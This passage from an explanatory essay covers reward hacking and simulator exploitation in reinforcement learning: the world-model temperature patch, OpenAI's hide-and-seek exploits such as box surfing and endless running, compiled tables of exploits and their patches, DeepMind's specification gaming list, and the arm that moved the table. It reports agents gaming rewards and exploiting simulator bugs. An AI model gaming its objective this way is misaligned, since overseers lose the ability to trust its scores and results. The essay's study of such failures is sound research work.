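At τ = 1 nothing changes. Below 1, likely events become even more likely, and above 1, unlikely events happen more often.

Suppose a controller finds a movement that makes M predict only a 1% chance of a monster firing at each step. At τ = 0.5, the formula squares both probabilities, so the chance of firing falls to 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9801), or about 0.01%. The table shows how well this hypothetical exploit would work at the five temperatures Ha and Schmidhuber tested.

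| Temperature | Chance of firing at each step | Chance of no fireball in 100 steps (about three seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | practically zero | practically 100% |
| 0.50 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1.00 | 1% | 37% |
| 1.15 | 1.8% | 16% |
| 1.30 | 2.8% | 6% |

A small increase in temperature therefore makes a big difference to an exploit that has to work at every step. The wider bell curves have a similar effect. Each randomly drawn frame feeds into the next prediction, so the randomness repeatedly disrupts a controller that relies on bringing M's hidden state into one exact condition, much as sticky actions disrupt a memorised sequence of moves. A controller that dodges fireballs as they approach can adjust to these disturbances.

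### Too little randomness and too much

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each temperature and tested it in 100 episodes of the real game. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the standard deviation.

| Temperature | In the learned simulator | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
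| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

For comparison, an agent that acted at random survived 210 steps in the real game, and the best agent on a public leaderboard survived 820.

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the controller does. The simulator almost always draws from the most likely bell curve, so it never draws from the one that produces a fireball. The controller gets a nearly perfect score without dodging anything, but it does no better than random play in the real game.

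Most of the improvement came between temperatures of 0.50 and 1.00. A temperature of 1.00 leaves M's probabilities unchanged, so this step only restored the randomness M had learned from the recordings, and that was enough to solve the task. Raising the temperature to 1.15 added another 224 steps. With 100 test episodes per temperature, luck in testing is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the table has only one result per temperature, and another training run might have produced a different gap.

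At 1.30 the score fell again. Fireballs moved less predictably, and the agent sometimes died for no apparent reason. Dodging well then made less difference to survival, so it was harder to distinguish good controllers from bad ones in the evolutionary search. But the controller trained at 1.30 was much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 139 steps instead of 556. Ha and Schmidhuber describe its strategy as less risky, and someone who cared more about avoiding early deaths than about the average score might have preferred it.

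Ha and Schmidhuber chose a temperature of 1.15 for their main result and supported that choice with scores from the real game. The simulator's scores could not have supported it, because they were highest at 0.10 and fell with every increase in temperature. So although the controller never trained in the real game, the patch depended on testing there. Such testing is easy with Doom but could be expensive with a physical robot. Because they picked the best of five settings and reported its score from the same tests, the result also looks slightly better than it would in a fresh test.

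The exact temperature may not matter much. In *world models experiments*, his June 2018 guide to reproducing the work, Ha gave instructions for training at a temperature of 1.25 and told readers to expect an average of over 900 steps in the real game.

### A patch without a diagnosis

Nobody worked out which movements or hidden states stopped the fireballs. Sims had eliminated the free energy in his simulator by replacing its integrator, but raising the temperature didn't correct M's errors. It reduced how much the agent gained by exploiting them. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, describes adjusting the temperature as a way to control "the tradeoff between realism and exploitability".

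Such a patch also works against exploits nobody has noticed, as long as they depend on precise predictions. But it can do little about an event to which M wrongly gives a near-zero probability. If M gives a real danger a probability of one in a million, a temperature of 1.15 raises that only to about one in 165,000, and the controller will still hardly ever encounter the danger in training.

The simulator's handling of death left another possible loophole. Ha and Schmidhuber ended an episode whenever M put the probability of death above 50%, which they found more stable than deciding at random. A controller that kept this probability at 49% would never die in the simulator, even though a 49% chance of death at each step implies surviving only about two steps on average. Ha and Schmidhuber don't report any controller that did this, and the temperature setting would not have closed the loophole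 directly.

Ha and Schmidhuber also proposed a more thorough repair for harder tasks. The trained controller would play the real game, they would add recordings of its play to M's training data, and the controller would then train again in the improved simulator. If M had wrongly predicted that a movement stopped the monsters from firing, the new recordings would show them firing. Continuing human feedback corrected reward models in a similar way, and neither method requires researchers to diagnose the exploit first. This repair was unnecessary for Take Cover, where one round of training was enough.

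### Learned simulators since 2018

Learned simulators have since become much larger. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used one with 2 billion parameters to train the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play.

Researchers now call the problem model exploitation, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that better prediction alone can't eliminate it. The paper proves that if an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, an imperfect simulator will rank at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, unless it ranks every pair correctly despite its errors or all policies score the same. The proof covers worlds with a finite number of states and actions.

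The paper also shows how the possible damage grows as the agent plans further ahead. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than 0.1 percentage points. If one policy scores higher in the simulator and another scores higher in reality, there is a limit that the two margins cannot both exceed. With a discount factor of 0.9, which makes an agent look about 10 steps ahead, that limit is 0.1 points out of a possible 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, or about 100 steps, it is 10 points out of a possible 100.

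One remedy is therefore to keep predictions short. The agent in *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans a short way ahead and makes a new plan at every step. On a task with a simulated two-part pendulum, the rewards it predicted were close to those it received, which suggests it was not exploiting the simulator. The test covered only three training runs on one task.

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot-arm policies inside a video-generating network. They shortened the predictions in another way, by starting some practice episodes just before the point where the robot tended to fail. They also used the kind of repeated training that Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed, because success in the generated videos kept rising while success in the test environment lagged behind.

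Their results show how much the choice of new data matters. With a video simulator trained on 1,500 recordings of the original policy, robots succeeded in 75.8% of tests on two sets of tasks. Adding 1,000 more recordings of the same policy raised this to 77.5%. When the extra 1,000 recordings came from the partly trained policy instead, the success rate was 82.5%. Those recordings covered the situations that the partly trained policy reached, including any in which it benefited from the simulator's mistakes.

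The method most similar to the temperature patch is a penalty for unreliable predictions. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to give each generated clip a score *H* between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less trustworthy clips. They then multiplied the clip's reward by 1 − α*H*, where α sets the strength of the penalty. If *H* is 0.5, an α of 0.3 cuts the reward by 15% and an α of 1 cuts it by half.

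As with temperature, too small or too large a penalty hurt performance. An α of 0.3 worked best on two sets of tasks, and an α of 1 worked best on the third, where the predictions were worse. Chen and colleagues chose the value for each set by comparing success rates in the test environment, so people still had to adjust the patch using results from outside the learned simulator.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a simulator on recordings of 200 tasks and found that its errors were concentrated in situations that the recordings seldom covered. One warning sign they used was how much the results varied when they ran the same prediction several times with different random numbers.

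They then used these warning signs to choose which actions to try in the real environment, so that the new recordings covered the situations the simulator predicted worst. As few as 50 of these recorded episodes were enough to adapt the simulator to an environment it had not been trained on. Ha and Schmidhuber had suggested something similar in 2018, rewarding the controller for visiting places where M predicted badly.

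## OpenAI's hide-and-seek: which exploits were patched and which were kept

In a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI published in September 2019, both teams learned, so when one found an exploit, the other could sometimes find a defence. The monsters in Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator, by contrast, could not learn to counter the agent that stopped them from firing. OpenAI's researchers left the best-known hide-and-seek exploit, box surfing, in the game and counted it as one of six stages of progress. They penalised a second exploit, and it is unclear what they did about two others.

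### The rules

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The arena held movable boxes and ramps, and immovable walls whose layout changed from game to game. The game ran in MuJoCo, a physics engine that researchers often use to simulate robots. An agent could move in any horizontal direction, turn, drag a nearby object, or lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

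A game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, called the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

In most of the earlier cases, an exploit raised the reward, so a researcher could have looked for a jump in the graph. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain was the other's loss, so a rising score for the hiders might mean that they had improved, that they had found a bug or that the seekers had got worse. OpenAI warned in its blog post that reward is a poor measure of progress in such a game. The researchers also tracked how agents moved objects, but this can mislead too, since the total distance a box travels doesn't show where it went.

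### Six stages in 458 million games

The agents began by running about. Over several hundred million games, each team then learned to defeat what the other had just learned.

| Stage | Games played by then | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | From the start | Seekers chase hiders, who run away |
| 2. Shelters | 25 million | Hiders block doorways with boxes or build a fort |
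| 3. Ramps | 100 million | Seekers push a ramp against the fort and climb in |
| 4. Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 5. Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort |
| 6. Surf defence | 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes before they build |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts the start of box surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games. Bowen Baker led the project and later studied how language models exploit their training tasks. He told Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, that the games took five days, with about 4,000 running in parallel. That is roughly 1,000 finished games per second.

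According to Quanta Magazine, the first four stages did not surprise the team, and after the fourth the researchers suspected that the agents had nothing more to learn. At that point they had run less than a quarter of the eventual total of games. Box surfing appeared 270 million games later, or about three days at the average speed. If they had stopped at 120 million games, they would have reported only four stages and probably never known about the flaw that made surfing possible. A long period without new strategies is therefore weak evidence that an environment has no more exploits.

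### How a seeker rides a box

The boxes were too tall to climb without a ramp. By the fourth stage the hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, but the seekers could still climb them. The seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, walk up the ramp and step onto the box. Then they grabbed the box under them and moved with it, high enough to see over the walls of the fort.

A person standing on a crate can't move it by pulling on it, because their feet push back on it just as hard and the two forces cancel. People move by pushing against the ground, but the simulation moved an agent by applying a force to its body, whether or not it was touching the ground. Grabbing an object tied it to the agent, so the force that moved an agent standing on a box also moved the box.

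Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent and the box weigh 10 kilograms each and the friction coefficient between box and floor is 0.2. Friction can then resist with up to 0.2 × 20 × 9.8 = 39 newtons. If the software pushes the agent with 60 newtons, the remaining 21 newtons accelerate the combined 20 kilograms, so box and rider speed up by about 1 metre per second every second. A real person on a real crate would be pushing against the crate itself, so the forces would cancel and leave no net push. Some of Sims's creatures had moved by hitting themselves with paddles because that simulator did not conserve momentum either.

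The exploit looks easy to patch by preventing an agent from grabbing the box it is standing on. OpenAI later released the code that builds the environments and recommended in the instructions that mechanics such as grabbing and locking be added in a separate layer around the simulation, so this patch would probably not have involved the physics engine. Stopping an agent from pushing itself whenever it was off the floor would have been a cruder fix, because agents also need to push themselves up ramps.

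### A discovery and an unwanted behaviour

Baker and colleagues kept box surfing and presented it as one of the strategies that competition had produced. Baker told Benson that it had probably surprised the team most, and told Quanta that it was exciting. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that the team "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies.

Baker and colleagues present surfing as a result elsewhere in the paper, but near the end they list it among the ways agents had exploited small inaccuracies, along with hiders running away from the arena behind boxes. They call these "unwanted behaviors" and propose research into building environments without them.

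Both descriptions are defensible, because the researchers had not set out to teach any particular way of finding a hider. They wanted to know whether competition would lead agents to use objects in new ways, and surfing showed that it could. But surfing is not evidence that agents learned something that would work in the physical world, and the prospect of such learning was part of the appeal of a realistic physics engine. Discounting surfing for this reason also means discounting the sixth stage, because the hiders locked the boxes only to prevent surfing, and that would leave four of the six stages.

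### The other team as a substitute for a patch

The hiders learned to lock every box they were not going to use, which left the seekers with no box to surf on. Researchers did not have to diagnose the fault or change any code. The hiders took about 78 million games to learn this defense, or some 20 hours of training at the average speed, and the exploit kept working until then.

This resembles the way continuing human feedback corrected reward models, except that the correction came from agents that lost points whenever the exploit worked. The flaw remained in the game, so a seeker could still surf on any box that the hiders failed to lock. Surfing would presumably have worked as well as before if the trained seekers had played against beginners. The hiders also had to use part of each preparation phase to lock boxes, which a small change to the code would have made unnecessary.

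Locking everything was not a complete defence either. Baker and colleagues report in a footnote that the hiders' reward still fell after they had learned this strategy, though *Ready or Not*, a newsletter article on the experiment, calls it "unbeatable".

An opponent can take the place of a patch by adapting, but only if the exploit loses it points and the rules give it a way to respond. Locking happened to work against surfing. The seekers seem to have had no response to a hider that ran out of the arena and never stopped, and they could not use a ramp that no longer existed. These rewards ruled out any exploit that helped both teams, but in a game where one team's gain was not the other's loss, neither team would have had a reason to stop such an exploit.

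### Running away, and the penalty for it

The researchers clearly did patch one exploit, which was running away. According to the captions to OpenAI's videos, reproduced by Packt Hub, hiders would in rare cases take a box and run with it endlessly if there were no explicit negative rewards for leaving the play area. On an unlimited floor, a hider can stay out of sight until the game ends by keeping a box between itself and its pursuers.

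Baker and colleagues gave agents a penalty of −10 for going outside a square 18 metres wide. If the penalty applies at every step, going outside is worse for a hider than being seen, because a hider that is outside and unseen scores 1 − 10 = −9 for that step, while one inside and in full view of a seeker scores −1. A solid wall could have kept hiders in without changing the reward, but walls in this simulator also had a weakness.

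The caption links the penalty to the exploit more directly than the paper's description of the rules does. In that description, Baker and colleagues say only that the penalty confines agents to a reasonable space, and a reader who saw only that might take it for an ordinary rule of the game.

### Ramps through walls and seekers in the air

Hiders also learned to get rid of the ramps. According to Benson, the hiders pushed them through the outside walls at certain angles. OpenAI's caption attributes this to "contact physics", the part of the simulator that decides what happens when two objects touch. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* also describes the exploit, and none of the three sources mentions a repair.

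Removing the ramps had the same aim as the hiders' strategy in the fourth stage, to keep the ramps away from the seekers, but it worked better because seekers can still use a locked ramp to board a box. Seekers needed a ramp to start surfing, so in the runs that reached the fifth stage, hiders must usually have left at least one of the two ramps in the arena. The researchers may have fixed the walls by then, or removing ramps may have been rare or occurred in another version of the game.

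Baker and colleagues also used a simpler version, with a single room in one quarter of the arena, where they penalised agents for taking objects outside as well as for leaving. This rule would discourage agents from throwing out a ramp. But the six stages came from a different version, so the rule is only a clue to what happened there.

In the fourth exploit, seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and "launch themselves upward", as OpenAI wrote in a tweet reproduced by Tech Monitor (2019). From the air they could see over walls. Neither OpenAI nor anyone else has published an explanation. One plausible cause is that the ramp pressed slightly into the wall and the simulator pushed the overlapping objects apart too hard, much as VoxCad's floor had thrown up the soft robots.

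| Exploit | Who gained | Response | Evidence of a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | Seekers | Hiders learned to lock boxes | The researchers kept it as the fifth stage |
| Endless running with a box | Hiders | −10 for leaving an 18-metre square | Baker and colleagues give the penalty, and OpenAI's caption gives the reason |
| Pushing ramps out of the arena | Hiders | Unknown in the main game | A simpler version penalised taking objects outside |
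| Launching off walls | Seekers | Unknown | None |

OpenAI's instructions for the released code cover the main game, the simpler version and one with food, but don't list exploits or repairs. The code itself could in principle fill the gaps, but the release contains the environments and some trained agents, not a complete record of the experiments. OpenAI has archived the code and expects no updates. In May 2024 a user asked on OpenAI's public issue list whether anyone could reproduce the hide-and-seek training, and the question was still open when the list was last saved.

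Baker and colleagues don't state a rule for which exploits they kept. Their rule may have been to keep exploits that led to more use of objects and remove those that ended the contest. Box surfing gave the hiders a new problem to solve, but the seekers could learn nothing from a hider running across an empty floor. Two of the four cases are too poorly documented to test this explanation.

### What the boundary penalty cost

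In another version of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. They learned to trap the seekers, although they could have built a wall around the food instead. The preparation phase probably made trapping easier, because the seekers stood still throughout.

Baker and colleagues report how much experience the agents needed before this strategy appeared, counted in samples, the individual steps from which the algorithm learns. The number depended heavily on the boundary penalty:

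- With no penalty, it took about 35 billion samples.
- With a penalty that applied only after the preparation phase, it took about 70 billion.
- With a penalty throughout the game, it took about 140 billion.

A rule meant only to keep agents in the arena could quadruple the training needed to learn a strategy that didn't involve leaving it. One possible reason is that an untrained agent dragging a long box will sometimes cross the boundary by accident. It then loses ten points, and the algorithm makes whatever the agent was doing less likely, including moving the box. The effect was largest when the penalty also applied during the preparation phase, when hiders do most of their building.

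Patching the reward also affects how agents learn behaviour that nobody wanted to discourage. At the scale of the hide-and-seek experiments, needing twice as many samples can mean days of extra computing. A research group with less computing power might have stopped training before the strategy appeared and concluded that competition did not produce it.

### How much the designers contributed

Baker and colleagues call the sequence of stages a self-supervised autocurriculum. In an autocurriculum, agents set one another increasingly hard problems as they improve. "Self-supervised" means that nobody has to write those problems or reward the individual skills. The description is accurate in this narrow sense, because no agent was rewarded specifically for building a fort.

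OpenAI also compared competition with another way of getting agents to experiment without specific rewards. It counted how often agents had encountered each situation and trained them to seek out the rare ones. These agents moved boxes around with no apparent purpose, and they interacted with objects less meaningfully as the researchers included more information in the definition of a situation. The objects and physics alone were therefore not enough to produce forts.

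But the stages also depended on how varied the games were. When Baker and colleagues retrained the agents with less randomness in the set-up, the number of stages fell from six to as few as two. In some of these versions, the hiders used boxes as moving shields and ran away, much like the exploit the boundary penalty was meant to prevent. When the walls, objects and teams keep changing, agents gain little from a trick that works in only one arena. Random variation thus helped steer agents away from an exploit, as sticky actions had in the Atari games, although the researchers had to decide what to vary.

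Baker and colleagues found that smaller decisions also affected training. Agents needed far more experience if the arena wasn't guaranteed to contain enough long boxes, or if each agent had its own locks instead of sharing them with its team. Each agent chose its actions from what it could see, but during training the critic, a network that estimated how well the game was going, received information about everything in the arena, including hidden objects and agents. The agents needed the critic to have this information to progress through the stages.

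Computing power also limited which behaviors appeared. The algorithm learned from large batches of experience. When OpenAI reduced the batch size to 8,000 or 16,000, the agents never reached the fourth stage within the number of games they were allowed, so an experiment with too little computing power would have shown only forts and ramps.

All this makes the result less spontaneous than the videos suggest, but not trivial. The designers supplied ramps that fitted the walls and could be locked in place, but the agents still had to discover how to use them. Baker and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and say that the game as it stands will probably not produce more than the six stages. The objects the designers put in limited the possible strategies.

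Later work on hide-and-seek gives some idea of how design choices affect what agents learn. In *Visual hide and seek* (2019), Chen, Song and colleagues trained a prey to escape a predator among obstacles, and varied the prey's weaknesses to see how they affected what it learned. *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), which used flying agents, guided them more. It replaced the ramps with windows and doorways, rewarded hiders for closing them, and made the building harder in four stages. Hiders that started without these stages learned only to run away in the 3.3 million steps of the comparison.

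The 2023 paper reports that its hiders learned to build shelters after 2.3 million steps, compared with 25 million for OpenAI's. But OpenAI's figure counts games of 240 steps each, or 6 billion steps in total. The flying agents therefore learned even faster by comparison, though their problem was easier, with a direct reward for building shelters. They learned chasing and fort building, the first two of OpenAI's stages, and could not have repeated the rest because their arena had no ramps.

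### Was it progress?

Researchers outside OpenAI disagreed about the value of the result. Danny Lange of the games company Unity told Quanta Magazine that the agents' use of tools was impressive. Wojciech Jaśkowski of the Swiss company Nnaisense saw "no groundbreaking methods" in the work and asked why anyone should be surprised after agents had learned to play Dota and StarCraft. Igor Mordatch, one of the hide-and-seek researchers, replied that those games gave agents less freedom, while hide-and-seek let them make their own tools.

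Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether the work was meant to imitate evolution, which fits an animal to one niche over many generations, or the ability of people and some animals to solve a new problem on the spot. OpenAI's own tests suggest that it had achieved mainly the first. The researchers gave trained agents new tasks, such as building a shelter to order, and on many of them the agents did better than agents that started from scratch, but not dramatically better. The trained agents could move boxes precisely in hide-and-seek, but needed a lot of new training to use that skill for anything else. OpenAI attributed this to the agents having learned skills that were tied too closely to the original game. Baker told Quanta that the agents were far from anything the team would consider intelligent.

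*Ready or Not* has a more practical reservation, that a method needing 480 million rounds can be used only in simulation. A physical robot would wear out after thousands. Each round also gives the agents another chance to find a mistake in the simulator's physics and exploit it.

Engadget reports that Baker saw the glitches more hopefully, as a sign that such systems might find solutions people would not think of. The seekers had found one by riding on boxes, but it worked because of a rule about forces that holds only in OpenAI's arena. No one could have learned that from the seekers' score or from how the hiders responded to the trick.

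## How the patches were reported, and what the record leaves out

The clearest explanation of the patch for one of the hide-and-seek exploits is in a video caption. Explanations of other patches are just as scattered. The table covers twenty of the exploits described so far.

| Exploit | Who noticed, and from what sign | What they changed | Did the exploit return? | Where someone explained the change |
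|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling walkers | Sims, probably while viewing the best creatures | Environment (settling period) | Not in walking, but toppling helped in the cube contest | Sims's 1994 paper |
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Sims; unrealistic speeds | Environment (integrator) | No report | Lehman and colleagues |
| Robots climbing walls in NERO | Not stated; a wiggle that climbed walls | Environment (engine bug) | No | Lehman and colleagues |
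| Self-copying programs | Ofria; copying rates kept rising | Test, three times | Twice | Lehman and colleagues |
| Carbon atoms at one point | Punch and the physicists; an impossible structure | Environment (energy model) | Yes, as another impossible result | Lehman and colleagues |
| Towers that did not jump | Krcah; tall, motionless bodies | Fitness | Yes, as a somersault | Lehman and colleagues |
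| Vibrating soft robots | Cheney's team; sign not stated | Environment (damping, time step, minimum size) | No report | Lehman and colleagues |
| Circling bicycle | Randløv and Alstrøm; circles around the start | Reward | Partly, as circles that drifted towards the goal | Their 1998 paper |
| Vibrating football robot | Andre and Teller; constant touching of the ball | No repair to this robot on record | Unknown | Ng and colleagues gave a general rule |
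| Circling boat | OpenAI; laps of a lagoon | Nothing reported | – | – |
| Memorised Atari games | Machado's co-authors; they built a program to show it | Environment (sticky actions) | Only where people leave the rule off | Machado and colleagues' 2017 paper |
| Q*bert's blinking platforms | Chrabaszcz and colleagues; scores near a million | Nothing | – | – |
| Montezuma's treasure room | Ecoffet and colleagues; sign not stated | Training data | Rarely or never | Their 2019 paper |
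| Hand in front of the camera | OpenAI; the hand only appeared to grasp | Environment (white lines) | No report | OpenAI's blog post |
| Endless Pong rallies | Christiano and colleagues; repetitive rallies | Training method (feedback throughout) | No report | Their 2017 paper |
| Deaths in Road Runner | Saunders and colleagues; videos | Training method (blocking, corrected labels) | Once, then rarely | Their 2017 paper |
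| Runaway StarCraft units | The benchmark's team; they looked at the behaviour | Environment (built-in combat program) | No report | Dharna and colleagues, 2026 |
| Monsters that never fired | Ha and Schmidhuber; fireballs disappeared | Environment (temperature) | No report | Their 2018 paper |
| Hiders running away | OpenAI; sign not stated | Reward (boundary penalty) | Similar behaviour in less varied games | A video caption |
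| Box surfing | OpenAI; seekers riding on boxes | Nothing, the researchers kept it | – | – |

Researchers tried to patch sixteen of the twenty exploits. Nine patches changed the environment, three the reward or fitness, three the training method or its data, and one the test. Reward patches must be much more common in practice than three in sixteen, because nearly all the practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed had designed their latest reward by trial and error. People probably make such changes too often to think them worth writing down.

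The technical papers on Sims's swimmers, the soft robots and the robot hand do not report these exploits.

In most cases a person could see the sign of an exploit, such as a boat going in circles. Ofria's programs had no bodies to watch, so he relied on a measurement. An exploit that looks like normal behaviour is less likely to appear in a table like this one.

### DeepMind's list

The best-known record of exploits is a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, started in April 2018. It began with 30 examples from several existing lists, and anyone can submit more through an online form. Krakovna edits the summaries and decides which submissions fit, leaving out behaviour that is merely surprising or poor. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples.

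An April 2024 copy of *Specification Gaming Examples* has 62 entries and eight columns. The columns give a title, a description, a video or picture, the authors, the original source with a link, and whoever passed the example on, also with a link. There is no column for who noticed the exploit, what anyone changed, or whether the change worked.

Two of the 62 descriptions explicitly mention a patch, meaning a change that a person made to the environment, reward, test or training in response to the exploit. One is about a game that simulates evolution, where the programmer had to remove a survival strategy in which creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves. The other is about Ofria's experiment. Counting implied patches would add a third, hide-and-seek, because its description says that hiders sometimes run away if there is no penalty for leaving the play area.

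Two more descriptions identify a cause but don't mention a fix. One is of the bicycle, and the other is of a Go program that learned to pass forever if passing was allowed.

Even the entries that involve patches can mislead. The description of Ofria's experiment ends with the failure of the second patch and leaves out the third, which worked. The entry on Krcah's jumping creatures gives only the second of his two scores, so a reader can't tell that this score was a patch.

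The list includes fourteen of the sixteen exploits in the table above that researchers tried to patch. One of the fourteen descriptions states that there was a patch, one implies it, and twelve don't mention it. So if an entry doesn't mention a patch, that is no evidence that nobody made one.

The omission makes sense because Krakovna has used the list partly to persuade people that these problems need general solutions. Fifty examples are more persuasive than one, because people who hear about a single exploit often reply that the designers could simply close that loophole.

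Krakovna's argument is reasonable, but a record of the repairs would test it better. It would be stronger if most first patches failed. But if most loopholes stayed closed after one small change, patching them one at a time would look more practical than the list suggests.

Recording the patches as well would take much more work. Krakovna estimated spending about ten hours in total on the list by the time it had around 50 examples. To add a column on patches, someone would have to search papers, captions and code, and often write to the researchers.

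Krakovna and colleagues discuss possible repairs in their 2020 essay. For the robot arm that flipped a red Lego block, they suggest that the reward should also have required the block to be the right way up and its underside to line up with the top of the blue block. They don't report whether anyone trained the arm with this revised reward.

### Stories passed on by word of mouth

Lehman and colleagues collected stories that had mostly never been published. They explain that when evolution exploits a bug, researchers usually see it as an obstacle and fix the bug or refocus the experiment. A surprise that happened once is a single data point, and surprise is subjective, so it doesn't fit the objective style that journals expect. The stories therefore spread within research groups and as comic relief in conference talks, where details can change or disappear.

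The organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution, the field that studies evolution inside computers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand. The organisers describe the collection as fact-checked.

Lehman and colleagues sort the 32 cases into four groups, and only two of these cover exploits, one for badly chosen fitness functions and one for bugs. The other two cover solutions that were better than the researchers had expected and solutions that resembled something in nature. The numbers 32 and 90 therefore don't measure how often evolution exploits a flaw. They show only that the organisers left out almost two thirds of the submissions to make what they call a "greatest hits" collection.

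The collection is still the source for six of the sixteen attempted patches in the table. Fourteen of the 62 entries on DeepMind's list also came from it, so the two records are not independent. When an exploit appears in both, it is usually because one compiler read the other's work, not because two people saw the exploit.

### The amusing and the solved

Both collections favour exploits that make good stories. On DeepMind's list, 28 of the 62 entries link to a video or picture. In one entry, a simulated robot meant to make pancakes threw a pancake as high as it could, because its score depended on how long the pancake stayed off the ground. In another, a hobbyist trained a robot vacuum not to hit things with its bumpers, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back.

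Publicity reinforces this preference. A commenter in the forum discussion *Specification gaming examples in AI* noted that the list had received a number of new submissions after a burst of attention. People who find the list through its funniest entries will probably send in more like them.

A dull exploit can matter as much as an amusing one. The sensor readings from Osei's cleaning robot, which hid dirt under a rug, would not have made anyone laugh. An agent that gains 3% from a rounding error may never attract attention.

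Exploits that people solved are probably also reported more often than those they didn't. A team that repairs its simulator can finish the experiment and publish it, while a team that gives up may have nothing to publish. The carbon collaboration ended with the team giving up, and we know about it because someone answered a call for anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues also wanted to show practitioners how to overcome such obstacles, which is easier with examples where someone succeeded.

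Suppose 100 teams patch an exploit and half of the patches work. If 40% of the successful teams report their patch but only 10% of the unsuccessful teams do, readers will see 20 successes and five failures. Patches will seem to work 80% of the time instead of 50%.

The record could also be biased the other way, because people may find a patch that works the first time too dull to report. Krcah's second score, for example, is memorable because it produced a somersault. We can't tell which bias is stronger without knowing what people left out.

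### Version histories

The fullest reports of patches are in version histories, the lists of changes that software maintainers publish with each release. Gymnasium, for example, is a widely used collection of environments whose simulated robots run in MuJoCo, the physics engine used for hide-and-seek. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the robots, says they have appeared in hundreds if not thousands of papers. Version 5 of the robots, released in October 2024, corrected several errors in the rewards and physics.

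One error was in the points that some robots earn for staying "healthy", which mostly means keeping the body within a certain range of heights. Earlier versions gave these points at every step, even when the robot had fallen. An episode normally ends as soon as a walking robot falls, so the error usually added only one extra step's points. With a reward of one point per step, a robot that fell on its 20th step would have earned 20 points for survival instead of 19.

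An agent could therefore not have kept collecting reward by lying on the floor. But it received the mistaken reward on the step that should have discouraged falling, which may be why the Farama Foundation found that robots learned faster after the correction.

Another error affected Walker2d, a two-legged robot that moves in two dimensions. Its left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9, so the left foot could push about twice as hard against the floor before slipping. In version 5, both feet have a coefficient of 1.9.

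In its announcement, the foundation names no agent that exploited either error, and *Specification Gaming Examples* includes no such case. It would be hard to say what counts as exploiting the unequal feet, because any agent that learned to walk well on them had to adapt to them. Such an agent might have leaned more on the left foot, but a slight limp in a simulated robot probably wouldn't have made anyone suspicious.

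Version 5 also corrected a penalty for hard contacts that had always been zero, and several errors in the diagnostic information that the environments report alongside the reward. In some cases, the figure labelled as the penalty for moving the joints had been the penalty for contacts. The diagnostic errors don't affect training directly, but they could mislead a researcher using the separate figures to find out where an agent's reward came from.

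The Farama Foundation records similar repairs to other environments in its release notes. In Pusher, the block that a robot arm had to push was lighter than air, which began to cause problems in newer versions of MuJoCo. Lunar Lander did not always fully clear the old world before a new episode, and its optional wind did not change independently between episodes. In April 2026, a new version of a taxi game corrected a rain setting that had not worked as documented.

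These notes contain much of what the research papers leave out, including the date, the version number, a link to the discussion of the problem, and often the name of the person who made the change. Readers can tell from the new version number that scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. The foundation also keeps some old versions available. In June 2025 it moved versions 2 and 3 of the MuJoCo robots to a separate package for people who still depend on them.

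Version histories have the opposite gap from DeepMind's list. They describe the flaw and the repair but rarely record whether an agent exploited the flaw, so tracing an exploit from discovery to repair requires both kinds of record. Even both are not enough to trace the following case.

### The arm that moved the table

In the FetchPush environment, a robot arm has to push a block across a table to a target position. In 2018 a user named Chopra reported on GitHub that an arm had learned to move the table instead. The arm had trained with hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating the block's final position as if it had been the goal. DeepMind's list describes the exploit in one sentence and links to Chopra's report.

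The Farama Foundation's documentation, *Push*, shows why the reward allowed this. The environment measures the positions of the block and the target relative to the room. By default, the agent receives −1 at every step until the block is within five centimetres of the target, and 0 while it stays there. If the arm shoves the table and the block moves with it, the distance to the target shrinks just as if the arm had pushed the block.

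The reward doesn't depend on the table's position, and the 25 numbers in the agent's observation don't include it. The block and the target both start within 15 centimetres of the gripper in each horizontal direction, so they are never more than about 42 centimetres apart, and moving the table that far would always be enough to bring the block to the target.

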